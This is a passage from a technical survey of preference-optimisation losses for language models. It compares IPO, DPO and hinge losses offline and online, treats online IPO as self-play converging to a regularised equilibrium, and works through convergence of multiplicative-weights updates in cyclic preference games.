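In IPO the payoff of a response is w(y), its win rate against ν. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as the RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward. The policy should therefore satisfy h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/τ. The dataset contains no win rates, only one judgement per pair, and the IPO loss gives every winner the same target:

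(h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))².

Azar and colleagues prove that minimising its average still recovers the differences in win rate. The argument takes three steps.

1. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of h. The target for h(y, y′) is thus +1/(2τ) when y wins and −1/(2τ) when it loses. Over many judges the average target is (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2)/τ, and a squared loss fits averages.
2. The policy cannot fit each pair separately, because h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′), where u(y) = log(π(y)/μ(y)). At the minimum, the errors over all the pairs that contain y must average to zero. This puts u(y) above the average u by the average target of y against ν, which is (w(y) − 1/2)/τ.
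3. Subtracting the same result for y′ gives u(y) − u(y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/τ, as required.

The cycle of A, B and C illustrates the averaging. With uniform sampling and τ = 1, the average targets are 0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. Differences around a cycle must add up to zero, but these targets add up to 0.6. Minimising the squared loss subtracts 0.2 from each target, which puts A 0.1 above B and C, with B and C level. The win rates of A, B and C, which are 0.567, 0.467 and 0.467, differ by the same amounts.

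The proof requires the two responses in each pair to be independent draws from the same ν, and ν must cover every response μ can produce. Always pairing the best of several samples with the worst breaks the first condition. The averaging also requires many comparisons for each response, or a network that generalises between similar responses. If each response appears in only one pair with one label, a network flexible enough to fit every label gives each winner a gap of exactly 1/(2τ), whether 51% or 99% of judges would have preferred it.

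### The hinge loss

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a loss that falls in a straight line until the winner leads by a set margin, and is zero from there on. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply it to the raw log-probabilities and add a term that trains on example answers. The added term replaces the KL penalty and saves keeping a second model in memory. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* uses a later version that includes the reference policy,

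max(0, 1 − τh(y⁺, y⁻)),

and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select a hinge loss of this kind in TRL, an open training library.

Minimising the hinge loss reveals which response the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is. With two responses, the minimum is at h = 1/τ for any preference probability between 1/2 and 1.

Zhao and colleagues trained a SLiC model with 770 million parameters on summaries sampled from their own starting model and judged by a ranking model. Human raters preferred its summaries to those from a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model by 66% to 34%, but the SLiC summaries were longer, and the two models did about equally well at equal length. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the outputs kept getting longer during training.

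### The logit as payoff and as link

The logit can serve as the payoff function Ψ, whose average the designer maximises. It also links DPO's log-ratios to the labels, since DPO fits the policy whose gaps τh, passed through σ, best predict the judgements. Both uses lead to the RLHF optimum when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the equivalence depends on this assumption.

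Without it, the two roles generally give different policies. At the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's predicted win rate against ν equals its actual win rate; DPO does not average logits. In the cyclic example, B and C have equal win rates and so get equal implicit rewards. A's win rate is 0.567, so its predicted probability of beating each of them must be 0.6, because (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567. The results below use a uniform reference policy and τ = 1.

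| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit as payoff | 0.449 | 0.271 | 0.280 |
| Logit as link (DPO) | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Probability as payoff (IPO) | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Using the logit as a payoff rather than a link can also change which response ranks first. In Azar and colleagues' table of four responses, raising P(y₁ ≻ y₂) from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the logit payoff rank y₁ above the Condorcet winner y₄. DPO on uniformly sampled pairs still ranks y₄ first, because its fit depends only on the win rates, and y₄ still has the highest. When the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from ν, DPO and IPO both order the responses' log-ratios by win rate, but they space them differently.

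### Two responses and a clear preference

The difference in spacing is easiest to see with two responses, a uniform reference policy, uniform sampling and τ = 1. Let p be the probability that judges prefer the better response. If comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, the better response has a win rate of (1/2 + p)/2 and the other has (3/2 − p)/2. IPO sets the log-odds of the better response to the difference between these win rates, p − 1/2, while DPO sets them to logit p. The table gives the resulting probability of the better response under each policy.

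| p | IPO | DPO | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 0.599 | 0.900 | 0.731 |
| 0.99 | 0.620 | 0.990 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.622 | no finite solution | 0.731 or more |

When p = 1, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio h grows, so no finite h minimises it at any τ. The IPO loss is minimised at h = 1/(2τ).

### Why DPO overfits

A few judges can agree unanimously by chance, and Azar and colleagues attribute the resulting overfitting to the unbounded logit payoff and the missing reward model. Separating the payoff from the link makes the first explanation more precise. A single unanimous pair makes the logit payoff infinite, but it doesn't always harm DPO. The DPO loss has no finite minimiser when some group of responses has won every recorded comparison against the rest, and at least one such comparison exists. For example, suppose judges compare each pair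 among three responses once. If the results form a cycle, no group is unbeaten, and DPO converges to the reference policy. If one response beats both others, DPO drives its probability to 1.

Azar and colleagues simulated the second case with 18,000 training steps per run. DPO converged to a single response for every τ they tried, while IPO kept a mixture when the penalty was strong. In a larger simulation, judges were indifferent between 1,000 responses, so the best policy was the uniform reference policy. The dataset held 1,000 pairwise judgements, so each response appeared about twice on average, and a response that appears twice loses both times with probability 1/4. DPO gave some of the responses that lost both times a probability of about e^(−57). Both methods moved away from the uniform policy when τ was small, but only IPO returned towards it as τ grew. With 100 responses and more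 data, both methods approached the best policy, and IPO needed only a fraction of the judgements that DPO did.

In these simulations, each response has its own parameter and training runs almost to the limit. A language model shares parameters between responses and is usually trained on each pair only a few times, so its log-ratios stay finite. On the same data the ideal Bradley–Terry rewards are also infinite, but in two-stage RLHF developers regularise the reward model, and the resulting underfit keeps the second-stage policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so developers who use it have to rely on other measures, such as stopping early.

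### What IPO gives up

IPO's protection against false certainty also limits how much it learns when judges really do agree. At τ = 1, the better response gets a probability of 0.599 when 90% of judges prefer it and 0.622 when all of them do. A smaller τ widens the gaps for weak preferences as well as strong ones. To give the better response a probability of 0.99 at p = 0.99, IPO needs τ of about 0.107, and at that setting a preference of 0.6 produces a probability of 0.72. For the same two preferences, DPO at τ = 1 gives 0.99 and 0.60. The squared loss also penalises a winner that leads by more than 1/(2τ), so training reduces the lead.

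The fixed margin can leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if log(μ(y⁺)/μ(y⁻)) is below −1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss on the pair still gives the rejected response the higher probability. This happens when the rejected response is more than 1.65 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference policy at τ = 1, or more than about 148 times as likely at τ = 0.1. Even the larger ratio is plausible, since the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens and a longer answer can easily be thousands of times less likely than a short one.

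Evidence from a trained model fits the worry that IPO learns too little. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, compared the losses on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 13.5% to 25.1%, IPO to 20.4% and SLiC to 15.1%. But results from one model and one benchmark can't separate the effect of the loss from that of tuning, and IPO's results depend heavily on τ.

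### DPO against reward-based training

In theory, DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum, even when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues prove this for any preferences for which the reward fit has a finite minimum. Every reward function has an optimal policy, every policy with the same support as μ is optimal for some reward, and the DPO loss of the policy equals the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward, so minimising one loss minimises the other. When preferences are cyclic, the results of both methods also depend in the same way on which responses the judges compared.

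The proof assumes unlimited data and networks that can represent any reward and any policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops these assumptions one at a time. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and scores a policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on which network, reward or policy, has too little capacity.

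| | Reward network adequate | Reward network too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network adequate** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy network too weak** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If only the policy network is too weak to represent the optimal policy, two-stage RLHF still learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose log-ratios best predict the judgements, which may not be the one that earns the most reward. If only the reward network is too weak to represent the true reward, RLHF optimises a wrong reward, while DPO avoids this error because it doesn't train a separate reward model. If both networks are too weak but can represent exactly the same reward differences, the two methods perform equally well.

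A policy is also harder to represent than a reward, because it chooses one token at a time and the right probability for each token depends on the value of everything that could follow. A reward model only scores the finished response. Shi, Song and colleagues argue that DPO therefore needs more data than learning a reward model. In their example, responses have two tokens and the reward of the first depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerators are about 69 for the reward model and 1,000 for DPO.

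This advantage is of limited practical use. The fast rate requires searching for the best set of k features, which takes a lot of computation. The guarantee for an estimator that needs less computation is √(k log(d)/n), which exceeds d/n once n is larger than d²/(k log d). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², so the theorem does not show an advantage for this estimator.

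Shi, Song and colleagues also ran experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than a version of DPO that collects fresh responses when the policy was weakened, and worse when the reward model was. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank. The models are small by current standards, but the direction of the results matches the theory.

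Yang and colleagues locate the difference in the reference policy. They claim that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response of every pair the higher probability. This fails when

log(μ(y⁺)/μ(y⁻)) ≤ −(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/τ.

Suppose 90% of judges prefer y⁺, μ makes y⁻ twenty times as likely as y⁺, and τ = 1. The preference multiplies the odds of y⁺ by 9, so the odds at the RLHF optimum are 9 to 20, and y⁺ gets 31% of the pair's probability. With unlimited data, DPO gives the same 31%, as Azar and colleagues proved. The claim is too strong as a statement about optima, because the derivation of DPO does not depend on the sign of the optimum's log-odds.

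The paper's claims about training are better supported. The DPO loss can fall steadily while the rejected response remains more likely than the preferred one, so a falling loss does not show that the model has come to agree with the judges. Yang and colleagues add that the gradient fades before the preferred response becomes more likely. How much it fades depends on μ. If μ favours the rejected response by twenty to one and τ = 0.1, the factor σ(−τh) drops only from 0.50 to 0.43 by the time the two responses are equally likely. If the reference log-ratio is −50, it drops to 0.007, and training may stall. To address this, they add a margin inside the logistic function, which raised the AlpacaEval score from DPO's 25.1% to 26.6% and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, from 28.9% to 32.6%.

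DPO and IPO also depart from RLHF when responses are missing from the data. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) by the same factor changes neither loss. Suppose μ is uniform over three responses, the data compare only the first two, and 90% of judges prefer the first. At τ = 1, the policies (0.600, 0.067, 0.333) and (0.009, 0.001, 0.990) both minimise the DPO loss, although their KL divergences from μ are 0.25 and 1.04. The second policy almost always gives a response that no judge has seen. In practice, the preferred response's probability can fall during DPO training, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a different loss when it does.

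RLHF detects such drift because it computes the reward and the penalty on responses that the policy produces. Jiang and colleagues propose an offline remedy, which adds a loss term that keeps training the model on the examples used to train the reference policy. This term limits the drift but provides no judgments of the responses missing from the dataset.

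## When the model supplies the responses: which losses lead to the equilibrium

In online training, judges compare responses that the current policy has just produced, so if the policy drifts towards responses missing from an old dataset, those responses are soon judged. Online training also has a different target. Offline IPO finds the policy that does best against the fixed policy that generated the dataset. When both responses come from the current policy, that policy is also the opponent, so the opponent improves whenever the policy does. Training can then settle at the regularised equilibrium with IPO's squared loss, but it generally settles elsewhere with DPO's logistic loss.

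### Online IPO and its fixed point

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* introduced online IPO, which keeps the IPO loss and replaces the dataset. At each step the current policy π produces two independent responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the better one. Training then takes a gradient step on

(h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is the same log-ratio gap as in the offline losses. The gradient covers the effect of the parameters on h, but leaves out their effect on which responses the policy produces.

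For data from a fixed policy ν, the IPO loss has its minimum at the policy proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ), where P(y ≻ ν) is the win rate of y against ν. In online IPO, ν is π itself. The policy therefore stops moving when the minimum for its own data is the policy it already has:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The right-hand side is the best response to π in the regularised game. A policy that satisfies the equation is a best response to itself, which makes it the unique regularised equilibrium.

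The second row below gives the equation's numerical solution for the running example of A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO on uniform data | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Online IPO | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 |
| Original equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

Against the online policy, A wins 52.2% of the time and B wins 44.2%. The difference divided by τ is 0.80, so A's probability is e^0.80, or about 2.23, times B's. Offline IPO treats B and C alike, but C becomes more valuable once the policy favours A, because C beats A.

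The equation assumes that π still gives every response nonzero probability. A policy that always gives the same answer produces only pairs of identical responses, which provide no gradient, so training leaves it unchanged whether or not the answer is good. The KL penalty discourages this collapse, but in this loss it acts only through sampled pairs and weakens as the alternatives become rare.

The equilibrium is also that of the judge used in training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* uses a trained preference model and adds the losses for the two possible outcomes, weighted by the model's estimate p and by 1 − p, instead of drawing a winner at random. This removes the noise of drawing a label and reduces the harm from a model whose estimates depend on the order of the responses. Each pair comes up equally often in both orders, so training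 acts on the average of the estimate for (y, y′) and one minus the estimate for (y′, y). The averages for the two orders add up to 1 even if the original estimates don't.

### The same gradient as self-play

Self-play in the regularised game moves the policy in the direction that raises its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. With u(y) = log(π(y)/μ(y)), that direction is

G = E[(P(y ≻ π) − τu(y)) ∇log π(y)], with y from π.

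The expected gradient of the online IPO loss is a negative multiple of G, the direction of the self-play update, so a gradient descent step on this loss is, in expectation, a self-play step.

1. Let p = P(y ≻ y′). Averaged over the two possible judgements, the loss on the pair is h² − (2p − 1)h/τ + 1/(4τ²). Its derivative with respect to h is 2[h − (p − 1/2)/τ].
2. The gradient of h is ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′). Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both this gradient and the bracket in step 1, so each response contributes the same amount on average. The expected gradient is therefore 4E[(h − (p − 1/2)/τ) ∇log π(y)].
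3. Averaging over y′ turns p into P(y ≻ π) and h into u(y) minus a constant. Constants drop out, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the average of ∇log π(y) under π is therefore zero. What remains is −(4/τ)G.

The paper states the factor as 2/τ because its proof counts only the outcomes in which the first response wins, which make up half of the loss as defined above. The numerical constant is harmless, but because of the division by τ, halving τ at a fixed learning rate also doubles the step under plain gradient descent. The paper's code avoids this by minimising τh² − h, which is the IPO loss multiplied by τ, with the constant term dropped.

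The identity holds for any network, including a language model or a table with one parameter per response. But a zero gradient implies an equilibrium only under a further assumption about the network. If a network shares parameters between responses, its gradient may be zero because no small change to its parameters helps, even though a policy it cannot represent would be a better response to its current one.

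### Why a minimiser isn't enough

The paper calls the regularised equilibrium the minimiser of the online IPO loss. This is true only if the data are held fixed while the loss is minimised. In training, each step changes the policy, which changes the data and so moves the loss's minimum. The equilibrium is the only policy that minimises the loss on the data it generates, but another policy can have a lower loss when each is evaluated on its own data.

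Suppose, for example, that there are only two responses, 90% of judges prefer the better one, μ is uniform and τ = 0.1. The log-odds of the better response at the equilibrium are (0.9 − 0.5)/0.1 = 4, so the equilibrium policy gives it 98.2% of the time. The table shows the average loss of several policies on pairs they produce themselves.

| Probability of the better response | Average loss on the policy's own pairs |
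|---|---|
| 0.500 (reference policy) | 25.0 |
| 0.794 | 22.1 |
| 0.881 | 22.5 |
| 0.982 (equilibrium) | 24.4 |

A pair of identical responses has a loss of 25 whatever the policy, and near the equilibrium most pairs are identical. The loss recorded during training therefore falls and then rises while the policy keeps approaching the equilibrium. The example also shows why the gradient must leave out the policy's effect on sampling. If the gradient included this effect, training would stop at 79.4%, where the policy still gives the worse response often enough that the two responses in a pair often differ.

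Training is also not guaranteed to reach a fixed point. Suppose a developer repeatedly collects pairs from the current policy and trains until the IPO loss on them reaches its minimum. In the running example with τ = 0.05 and a uniform starting policy, the first round gives A a probability of 0.79, the second gives C 0.67, the third gives B 0.49, and the fourth gives A 0.64. Each policy is the exact best response to the one before, and the sequence circles the equilibrium without approaching it.

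Online IPO takes small steps and samples new pairs after each one instead of solving every round to the end, but the evidence suggests it can still converge slowly. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, simulated games with ten responses, random preferences and exact gradients, which ruled out effects from sampling noise or a neural network. Online IPO in the form above failed to converge linearly, meaning that its distance from equilibrium did not shrink by a constant factor per step. How training approaches the equilibrium identified by the fixed-point result therefore depends on the choice of update.

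### Updating both responses

Online IPO and earlier forms of self-play also estimate the common gradient differently. Nash-MD-PG adjusts the probability of one response in each pair and uses the other only as its opponent. IPO adjusts both. Let

f(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τh(y, y′),

which is the part of the preference that the policy does not yet reflect. The one-sided estimate of the self-play direction is f(y, y′)∇log π(y). The two-sided estimate is

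½ f(y, y′)(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)),

the average of the one-sided estimates for y and for y′. Both versions have the same expected value, so the question is which is less noisy.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that the two-sided estimate has a variance no higher than the one-sided estimate if

E[f(y, y′)² ∇log π(y) · ∇log π(y′)] ≥ 0.

Roughly, this requires that on pairs with large errors f, a change that raises the probability of one response tends to raise that of the other too. Subtracting one gradient from the other then cancels the part they share.

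The condition is stronger than the conclusion needs, because the two one-sided estimates have the same distribution and averaging two such estimates never raises the variance. The condition also ensures that the estimates are not positively correlated, so their average has at most half the variance of either one. Updating the second response then reduces the variance at least as much as judging a second, independent pair.

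The gain can also be zero. If there are two equally likely responses, each with its own parameter, raising the probability of one is the same as lowering that of the other, so the two one-sided estimates coincide and averaging them changes nothing. The condition fails here, although the two-sided estimate is no worse than a one-sided one. For a language model, the size of the gain depends on how its responses share parameters, which the theory does not specify.

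### Where online DPO settles

A developer can put the DPO loss on the same stream of pairs. For pairs from any distribution ν, the DPO loss is at its minimum when each response's predicted win rate against ν equals its actual one. Setting ν = π gives the stationarity condition for online DPO, the condition under which its expected gradient is zero:

P(y ≻ π) = Σ π(y′) σ(τh(y, y′)), for every response y.

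At the regularised equilibrium, τh(y, y′) equals P(y ≻ π) − P(y′ ≻ π). The equilibrium is therefore stationary for online DPO only if

P(y ≻ π) = Σ π(y′) σ(P(y ≻ π) − P(y′ ≻ π)).

With two responses, the difference between their win rates is p − 1/2 against any opponent, and the condition reduces to p = σ(p − 1/2). At p = 0.8 the right-hand side is only 0.574. The equilibrium policy therefore implies a 57% preference under DPO's model, while judges prefer the better response 80% of the time, so DPO keeps raising that response's probability. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that the two sides are equal only at p = 1/2, so online DPO does not reach the regularised equilibrium in any two-response game with p ≠ 1/2, whatever the value of τ.

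The paper gives no general result for larger games, but a short argument covers them. Let W be the highest win rate of any response against the equilibrium policy π.

1. For the response with win rate W, all the differences W − P(y′ ≻ π) are zero or positive. For such values, σ(t) is at most 1/2 + t/4.
2. Averaged over π, the win rates of the responses equal 1/2, so the average difference is W − 1/2. The predicted win rate is therefore at most 1/2 + (W − 1/2)/4.
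3. This can equal W only if W = 1/2, which means that every response wins exactly half the time against π. The fixed-point equation then makes π equal to μ.

So if the reference policy can produce every response, online DPO is stationary at the regularised equilibrium only when the reference policy is already an original equilibrium. The exception noted in the paper, a symmetric cycle like rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, meets this condition. Every response wins half the time from the outset, so neither loss changes the policy. The same is true of the lopsided cycle of A, B and C if the reference policy is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2).

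When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, online DPO instead leads to the RLHF optimum. At this optimum, τh(y, y′) equals r(y) − r(y′), so the predicted probability is correct for each pair separately. Reweighting the pairs doesn't change this, so the optimum is stationary for pairs from any policy, including the current one. It is also the only stationary policy that gives every response some probability. With Bradley–Terry preferences and unlimited data covering every response, online and offline DPO therefore have the same target policy.

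When preferences are cyclic, a stationary policy of online DPO is the RLHF optimum for the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits judgements of the policy's own responses. Like an equilibrium, this policy is self-consistent, but the consistency is between the policy and the fitted reward.

The hinge loss fails the two-response test even more clearly. It is minimised at h = 1/τ, which is more than twice the gap at the regularised equilibrium, (p − 1/2)/τ, for any preference p strictly between 1/2 and 1. Online sampling doesn't help, because the minimum is at the same h for any opponent.

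The squared loss leads to the equilibrium because its derivative is linear in both h and the preference. Averaging over the opponent's responses therefore turns preference probabilities into win rates, which are the payoffs of the game. The logistic loss applies σ to h before averaging, so its derivative is not linear in h.

### Comparing the two losses at matching strengths

With two responses, online DPO settles at h = logit(p)/τ and online IPO at h = (p − 1/2)/τ. Near p = 1/2, the logit is four times as steep as the probability, so online DPO with strength τ gives nearly the same policy as online IPO with strength τ/4. The paper does not make this comparison, but it follows from the stationarity conditions.

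| p | h for online DPO at τ = 1 | h for online IPO at τ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1.386 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.96 |

The match is almost exact at 0.60 and poor at 0.95. No single conversion works for both weak and strong preferences.

With more than two responses, the match depends on the implicit reward gaps τh and can hold even when individual preferences are strong. If all the gaps are small, σ is nearly linear over their range, with slope 1/4, and the condition for online DPO at τ becomes the fixed-point equation for online IPO at τ/4. In the running example, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.8, but the cycle keeps every response's win rate close to one half, so the gaps stay small. The last column gives the duality gap in the original game.

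| | A | B | C | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.044 |
| Online DPO, τ = 0.4 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.367 | 0.044 |
| Online DPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.158 | 0.464 | 0.012 |

At equal τ, online DPO has a weaker effective penalty, which makes it appear much better at finding the original equilibrium. The advantage disappears when its τ is four times as large, so it is not evidence that the loss itself is better.

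The two methods settle on different policies when preferences are strong and contain no cycle. The example again has three responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 5, 1 and 0, but the reference policy is now uniform. Online DPO at τ = 1 settles at probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, while online IPO at τ = 1/4 settles at 0.779, 0.123 and 0.097. Once the best response has most of the probability, the other two have nearly equal win rates against the policy, so IPO keeps their probabilities close.

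A fair experiment therefore has to tune τ separately for each loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* reports a summarisation experiment with τ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, in which online IPO did best at 1 and online DPO at 5. These results are consistent with a ratio of about four, but the grid is too coarse to confirm it. IPO's score also declined much faster than DPO's as τ grew. The paper attributes this to a stronger regularising effect of IPO, but the difference in scale would account for at least part of the faster decline.

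### Separating the pair from the opponent

In online IPO, the current policy supplies the two responses whose probabilities change, and it also serves as the opponent that determines their win rates. Zhou and colleagues separate these roles in a generalised IPO loss. A distribution ρ supplies the pair, and a policy ν acts as the opponent:

E[(h(y, y′) − (P(y ≻ ν) − P(y′ ≻ ν))/τ)²], with (y, y′) from ρ.

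The target for each pair is now the difference in win rate itself. If the policy can represent all the targets at once and ρ covers every pair, the loss is zero only when π(y) is proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ). This policy depends on ν but not on ρ.

| Pairs (ρ) | Opponent (ν) | Policy with zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Fixed policy | Best response to the fixed policy |
| Current policy | Fixed policy | Best response to the fixed policy |
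| Current policy | Current policy | Regularised equilibrium |
| Uniform | Current policy | Regularised equilibrium |

A developer who samples responses from the current policy but scores each one by its win rate against a fixed baseline still gets a best response to that baseline, so fresh responses alone are not enough to reach the equilibrium. IPO-MD, a variant that samples responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, changes the opponent and therefore the fixed point.

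ρ does not need full coverage, as long as a chain of pairs links any two responses. For example, if ρ pairs A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the gaps for the first two pairs determine the gap between A and C. If ρ splits the responses into groups and never pairs responses from different groups, the loss does not determine the groups' relative probabilities.

Computing a win rate exactly would require comparisons with all the opponent's responses. Zhou and colleagues show that a single opponent response is enough for an unbiased gradient. They draw a third response y″ from ν and have a judge compare each of y and y′ with it. The target is 1/τ if only y beats y″, −1/τ if only y′ does, and zero if the two comparisons come out the same. This requires three responses and two judgements per pair. When y and y′ are independent draws from ν, the ordinary IPO loss has the same expected gradient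 with two responses and one judgement.

The choice of ρ controls how fast each response moves. Let θ(y) be the logit of response y, a separate parameter for each response from which a softmax produces the policy, and write θ_μ for the logits of the reference policy. The gradient of the loss is then

2Σ(ρ)(θ − θ_μ − Pν/τ),

where Pν lists the win rates against ν and Σ(ρ) is a matrix that depends only on which pairs ρ supplies. The bracket measures how far the logits are from satisfying the fixed-point equation, up to a constant that does not affect the policy. The matrix weights these errors. With n responses and uniform pairs, every error gets the weight 4/n. With pairs from the current policy, the error of response y gets the weight 4π(y). Among three responses, one with a probability of 0.01 thus has a weight of 0.04 instead of 1.33, and its logit corrects itself much more slowly.

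This probably explains the slow convergence of online IPO in the simulations by Zhou and colleagues. When they kept the current policy as the opponent but drew the pairs uniformly, the method did about as well as their extragradient algorithm at the larger penalty strengths. Drawing pairs uniformly was easy because the simulations had only ten responses. With a language model, almost all such pairs would be meaningless strings, so any practical version has to approximate uniform sampling.

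Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, use the same division to decide where training should be risk-averse. They replace an average with a risk measure, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Applying it to the opponent's responses changes the payoffs. A response that always beats half of the opponent's responses and always loses to the rest has the same average win rate as one that ties with all of them, but it does worse once bad match-ups count for more, so the equilibrium moves. Applying the risk measure to the pairs from ρ only directs training towards the pairs with the largest errors. This doesn't move the equilibrium, because every pair has zero error there.

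That last result assumes the policy can reach zero error. If the network cannot fit all the targets at once, ρ determines which pairs it fits best. Pairs from the current policy favour accuracy on the responses users will see, while uniform pairs spread the error over responses the model may almost never give.

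## Choosing an update that converges

The fixed-point equation identifies the policy at which training can stop, but training may never reach it. In a cyclic game, the responses that beat the current policy change as the policy changes, so an update that always makes those responses more likely can circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

### Why plain self-play circles

Let rₜ(y) = P(y ≻ πₜ) be the win rate of response y against the current policy πₜ. The simplest self-play update multiplies each probability by an exponential of that win rate:

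πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η rₜ(y)).

Game theorists call this the multiplicative-weights update. It is also online mirror descent with the KL divergence as its distance, because πₜ₊₁ is the policy π that maximises the win rate against πₜ minus KL(π, πₜ)/η.

In the running example (P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6), the win rates of A, B and C against the uniform policy are 0.567, 0.467 and 0.467. One step from that policy with η = 1 therefore gives (0.356, 0.322, 0.322). The original equilibrium π* is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), so the step raises A, which was already at its equilibrium probability, and lowers B and C equally, although C should rise.

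A short calculation shows that later steps don't repair this. When π* uses every response, it wins exactly half the time against any policy, and the change in distance from equilibrium over one step is

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*, πₜ) = log Σ πₜ(y) exp(η(rₜ(y) − 1/2)).

Under πₜ the average of rₜ(y) − 1/2 is zero, because a policy wins half the time against itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the right-hand side is positive unless all the win rates are equal. Every plain step therefore increases the KL divergence from equilibrium by roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, and a smaller η slows this drift but can't reverse it.

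Near the equilibrium of the running example, the policy circles it by about ω = 0.1 radians per step at η = 1, so a full circuit takes about 63 steps. Each step multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by √(1 + η²ω²), so the deviation grows by about 37% per circuit. At η = 0.1, a circuit takes about 630 steps and the deviation grows by about 3%.

### What the average policy achieves

Averaging all the policies works much better. If the policies followed an exactly closed circuit, every response's log-probability would end where it began, so all responses would have had the same total win rate over the circuit. Every response would therefore do equally well against the average of the policies along the circuit, which would make that average an equilibrium.

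The regret bound makes this precise for circuits that don't close. Regret measures how much more often the best single response would have beaten the successive opponents than the policy did. In self-play, the policy wins half the time at every step, and a fixed response y wins with average probability P(y ≻ π̄), where π̄ is the average policy. The regret per step is therefore max_y P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2, which is half the duality gap of π̄.

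*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting bound. After T steps with η = √(D/T), the duality gap of π̄ in the original game is at most 4√D/√T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. For three responses and a uniform start, D = log 3, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 takes about 7,000 steps. The bound applies to π̄ and does not limit where the final policy is on its orbit.

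Deploying π̄ means keeping every policy it averages. A developer can sample from it by picking one saved model at random for each response, so generation takes no more compute than usual, but an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 16 gigabytes of storage, and 7,000 copies take 112 terabytes. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model avoids this storage but generally gives a different policy. Munos and colleagues use a moving average of past parameters in their Nash-EMA algorithm and describe it as only a first-order approximation to a mixture of past policies. Developers therefore want last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

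### What a KL penalty adds

With a penalty of strength τ, the same update applied to the regularised game becomes

log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ητ) log πₜ(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η rₜ(y) + constant.

The first two terms pull the policy part of the way back to the reference policy μ at every step. Near the regularised equilibrium, each step multiplies the policy's distance from it by √((1 − ητ)² + η²ω²). The pull is proportional to η and the outward drift to η², so the policy spirals inwards if the step size is small enough, specifically if η < 2τ/(τ² + ω²).

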